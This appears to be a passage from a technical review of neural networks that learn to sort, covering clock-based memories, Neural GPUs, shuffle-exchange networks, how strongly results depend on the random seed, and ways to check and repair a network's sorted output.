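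The memory still has to grow with the input. He and Wu use counters, called clocks, that the controller can move but cannot read. The controller can only retrieve what it recorded the last time a clock had its current value. To reverse a string, it moves a clock forward once for each symbol it receives, then backward once for each symbol it returns. The same mechanism can act as a stack or as the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

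Each clock combines several cycles. Cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps together give 2,310 distinct readings. After that the readings repeat, and the controller may retrieve the wrong record. Because the controller does not receive the readings as input, the experimenter can replace the cycles after training. With larger cycles, networks trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols reversed a million symbols without error.

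With L joint readings and a longer string of n random bits, the theory predicts that the first L answers are right and the rest are right half the time. For L = 60 and n = 500, the predicted accuracy is 56%. The measured accuracies differed from these predictions by 0.27 percentage points on average, so this is an unusually clear demonstration of a memory wrapping around.

### The theory and the evidence from sorting

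He and Wu also trained their design to sort strings of k different symbols. Their procedure requires the position where each symbol after the smallest begins in the output, which takes k − 1 separate counts and therefore k − 1 clocks. In experiments with three, four and five symbols, no run with fewer clocks learned even the training lengths, but with k − 1 clocks at least one run for each k sorted exactly at every tested length.

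This is counting sort, so the memory it needs depends on the number of possible keys. Keys from 1 to 256 would take 255 clocks. He and Wu also built the memory by hand and trained only the controller, so the result shows that training can find a rule for using a suitable memory but leaves open whether it can find the memory itself.

Other sorting results fit the theory when the comparator is supplied. Comparing two keys gives the same few possible results at every list length, as a coincidence does, though it is not strictly a coincidence. Li and colleagues' controller failed on longer lists when its input grew with the list, and succeeded once that input had a fixed size. Cai and colleagues also prove their results by showing that no new situations arise in longer lists.

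Learned comparisons are a harder case. This theory treats soft attention as a coordinate, because the strength of a blurred match indicates how near two readings are. When He and Wu kept their clocks soft in testing, accuracy on tasks that read the past fell to between 48% and 71% at length 500. But the two-stage Transformers of Gatmiry and colleagues sorted much longer lists with soft attention. The best LSTM on the five-letter task also did well with graded counts in its state.

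These results don't refute the theory. If the training data don't determine how such a network behaves, as the theory holds, training can still produce the right behaviour. The LSTM's scores varied by more than 20 points between seeds, as one might expect if the data left its behaviour undetermined. But this makes the theory of little use for predicting which of these networks will fail. It identifies designs with a guarantee, and the lack of a guarantee is only weak evidence that a particular network will fail.

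One test for failures on longer lists needs only short inputs. If a network receives position numbers, the same amount can be added to all of them, so that a list of 16 starts at position 200 instead of 1. The sorted list should not change. He and Wu gave some networks a running step number and shifted it in this way. Networks trained on modular arithmetic changed 33% to 55% of their answers, and these networks also failed at length 500. Networks trained on three other tasks changed at most 0.05% of their answers and stayed exact.

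### Neural GPUs and shuffle-exchange networks

Some networks update the whole memory at once instead of choosing addresses. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which writes the input into a grid four cells wide and as long as the input. It then updates all cells together, n times for an input of n symbols. Each cell reads only nearby cells, and all cells use the same weights, so the grid can grow without retraining.

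After training on strings of up to 41 symbols, the Neural GPU sorted strings of zeros and ones, and the researchers found no errors at any length they tested, up to 4,001. They point out that sorting only two distinct symbols amounts to counting the zeros, so the test covers long inputs but only a very simple case of sorting.

The Neural GPU's total work grows with the square of the input's length. Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Šostaks (2019), in *Neural Shuffle-Exchange Networks*, reduced this to n log n with a design based on computer networks that route messages. It alternates two kinds of layer:

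- A switch layer divides the items into neighbouring pairs and applies the same small learned network to each pair. This network can pass the two items on, swap them or compute something new from both.
- A shuffle layer rearranges all items in a fixed way, like cutting a deck of cards in half and interleaving the halves.

With eight items, three switch layers can move any item to any place. A mirrored copy of the arrangement follows, so that all items can reach their places at the same time. The full network has five switch layers for 8 items and 17 for 512. The layers share weights, so the network can add layers for longer lists.

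The researchers trained the model on sequences of up to 64 symbols, with 12 possible symbols. At length 512, it did better than an improved Neural GPU and got about 95% of the symbols right, averaged over five runs, which leaves about 26 errors per list. If all 12 symbols are equally likely, a program that ignores the input and writes 12 equal-length blocks, one per symbol, in rising order would get about 84% right, so a model could reach much of the 95% without sorting.

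The network is also too shallow to sort by comparison alone. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks* (Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2021) cites a lower bound of about 3.27 log₂ n layers for sorting long lists with any fixed arrangement of compare-and-swap operations. The shuffle-exchange network has about 2 log₂ n. Freivalds and colleagues conclude that it exploits the small alphabet, and they found that a larger alphabet slowed training and eventually required a larger network.

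*Residual Shuffle-Exchange Network for Fast Processing of Long Sequences* (Draguns, Ozoliņš and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version with simpler switches that trains about four times faster. After training on inputs of length up to 64, it sorted very well up to length 256 but did slightly worse than the original on longer inputs. The two had performed similarly at the training length, so comparing them there would not have shown which one worked better on longer inputs.

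### Runs that differ only in their seed

Sometimes training does not find a sorting procedure at all, even for three numbers. Stabinger and colleagues looked for the smallest ordinary layered networks, without external memory, that could learn to sort three, four or five numbers. They had unlimited training data, and they knew that a small solution exists because they could build one by hand. For two numbers x₁ and x₂, for example,

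larger = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) and smaller = x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁).

| Numbers to sort | Weights in the hand-built network | Weights in the smallest network that learned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 97 |
| 4 | 144 | 235 |
| 5 | 340 | 1,446 |

Even these learned networks succeeded only after more than 50 attempts with the same architecture, because the result depended heavily on the starting weights. The difficulty grew so quickly that the researchers could not search meaningfully for six numbers. The hand-built networks are smaller, so capacity was evidently not the obstacle. But the smallest possible networks are probably an extreme case, because larger ones have more ways to reach a solution.

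In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) measured the effect of model size. They trained Neural GPUs on 13 tasks with about 15 seeds each and counted a run as successful if its error was below 1%. The number of filters is the number of values each cell holds.

| Filters | Runs that succeeded on training data | Runs that succeeded on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
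| 24 | 70% | 41% |
| 128 | 99% | 53% |
| 256 | 100% | 53% |

Larger networks were more likely to succeed, but nearly half of the runs that had learned the training data well failed on longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever had earlier trained 729 networks per task, varying seeds and settings, and usually only a few handled 2,000-bit numbers. The review *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) lists the Neural GPU and the networks in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* and *Neural Random-Access Machines* among the models that need many random restarts.

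Kaiser and Sutskever attribute the training problems of Neural Turing Machines to the depth of the computation. Each step depends on the one before, so training has to pass corrections back through every step, or 36 steps for 20 inputs and 16 outputs. They propose this explanation without including a Neural Turing Machine in their comparison or measuring how often its training fails.

### Failures that random tests miss

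Price and colleagues found that even Neural GPUs with over 99% accuracy on long random additions failed when a carry had to travel through many digits. Such carries are rare in random decimal additions, where the chance of a carry through k digits is about 10^−k, so neither training nor testing on random numbers reveals the problem.

They trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition with different seeds and measured the longest carry each could handle. For 94% of them, the limit was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% managed at least 33, and the best reached 112. At a success rate of 5.5%, an experimenter would need 53 runs for a 95% chance of finding one of these better networks. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the training length. Networks trained on 20-digit numbers usually handled carries of 20 digits but not of 30.

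All these failures were in arithmetic, and the researchers did not report similar tests on sorting. Shuffled runs of consecutive integers can test sorting networks the way long carries test addition, because they almost never appear in random data and they expose a procedure that only works on typical inputs. Experimenters can also use them to choose between networks trained from different seeds that all score 100% on random lists.

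Comparing networks trained from different seeds helps separate errors specific to one training run from errors the networks share. Some Neural GPUs could multiply 2 by 2 but failed when 99 zeros preceded each number. Different seeds failed on different products, so combining several networks would remove those errors. Nearly all of the networks failed on long carries, and combining them would not help there. If several networks trained to sort fail on the same lists, the architecture or the training data is probably at fault, but if each fails on different lists, a majority vote may be enough.

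When results vary with the random seed, the remedies with the most evidence are larger networks and a gradual curriculum. Price and colleagues' Neural GPUs learned decimal multiplication reliably only after training in base 2 and then in base 4 or 5, with base 4 working better. Most other changes raised the success rate by 10 percentage points at most, too little to detect without many runs. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) reports better generalisation from clipping values at fixed limits and penalising the network for exceeding them, a method similar to Robinson's rounding. For sorting Transformers, the scale of each layer's initial weights can also influence the outcome.

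### Checking the output and repairing it

A network that sometimes fails can still be useful for sorting, because checking an answer is easier than producing it. The check has two parts, and each takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list.

1. Go through the output once and confirm that no key is smaller than the one before it.
2. Keep a table of counts. Add one for every item in the input, subtract one for every item in the output, and confirm that all counts end at zero.

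For example, if the input is 7, 2, 9, 2 and the network returns 2, 7, 9, 9, the order is right but the counts are wrong. Subtracting the output counts from the input counts gives 1 for the number 2 and −1 for the number 9. If the network returns pointers, checking the counts is simpler because the program only has to confirm that each input position occurs exactly once. For a stable sort, it also has to confirm that the positions of tied items appear in increasing order.

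The program can also use the counts to repair the output. In the example, it deletes one 9 and inserts a 2, which gives 2, 2, 7, 9. If the items are right but a few are out of order, insertion sort fixes the list quickly, because its running time depends on how many pairs are in the wrong order. If there are many errors, the program can discard the network's answer and call an ordinary sort. With these repairs, the final list is always correct.

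This raises the question of what the network contributes, since the ordinary sort could have done the whole job. One answer is speed. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *NN-sort*, use a small network to guess where each key belongs, much as one might open a dictionary near the right page. The network has three layers, of 32, 8 and 4 units, and learns from earlier data how the keys are usually distributed. The system then works as follows:

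1. The network predicts a position for every key, and the program puts the key there if the position is free.
2. Keys whose position is already taken go into a separate list, which passes through the network again. Two or three rounds worked best.
3. An ordinary sort handles the keys that are still left over.
4. The program merges the resulting lists. When it meets a key that is out of order, it inserts that key in the right place.

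The last step makes the output correct even where the network's predictions are wrong. On data files of 200 to 500 megabytes, Zhu and colleagues found that the system was up to 4.8 times as fast as the standard C++ sort and up to 10.9 times as fast as the sort in the database Redis. Training took less than ten seconds. When they mixed in keys from a different distribution, the system stayed faster than the C++ sort until those keys made up about 45% of the data.

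Zhu and colleagues calculate that the worst case takes the usual n log n steps, counting about log n steps for each key that the program has to insert during merging. That is enough to find the right place for the key, but in an ordinary array the program would also have to move all the later keys, so a network with many errors could take more steps than they calculated.

The check depends on a comparator known to be right. When the items are pictures of numbers and the network must learn which picture comes first, a program can still confirm that every picture appears exactly once, but it needs the true numbers to confirm the order.
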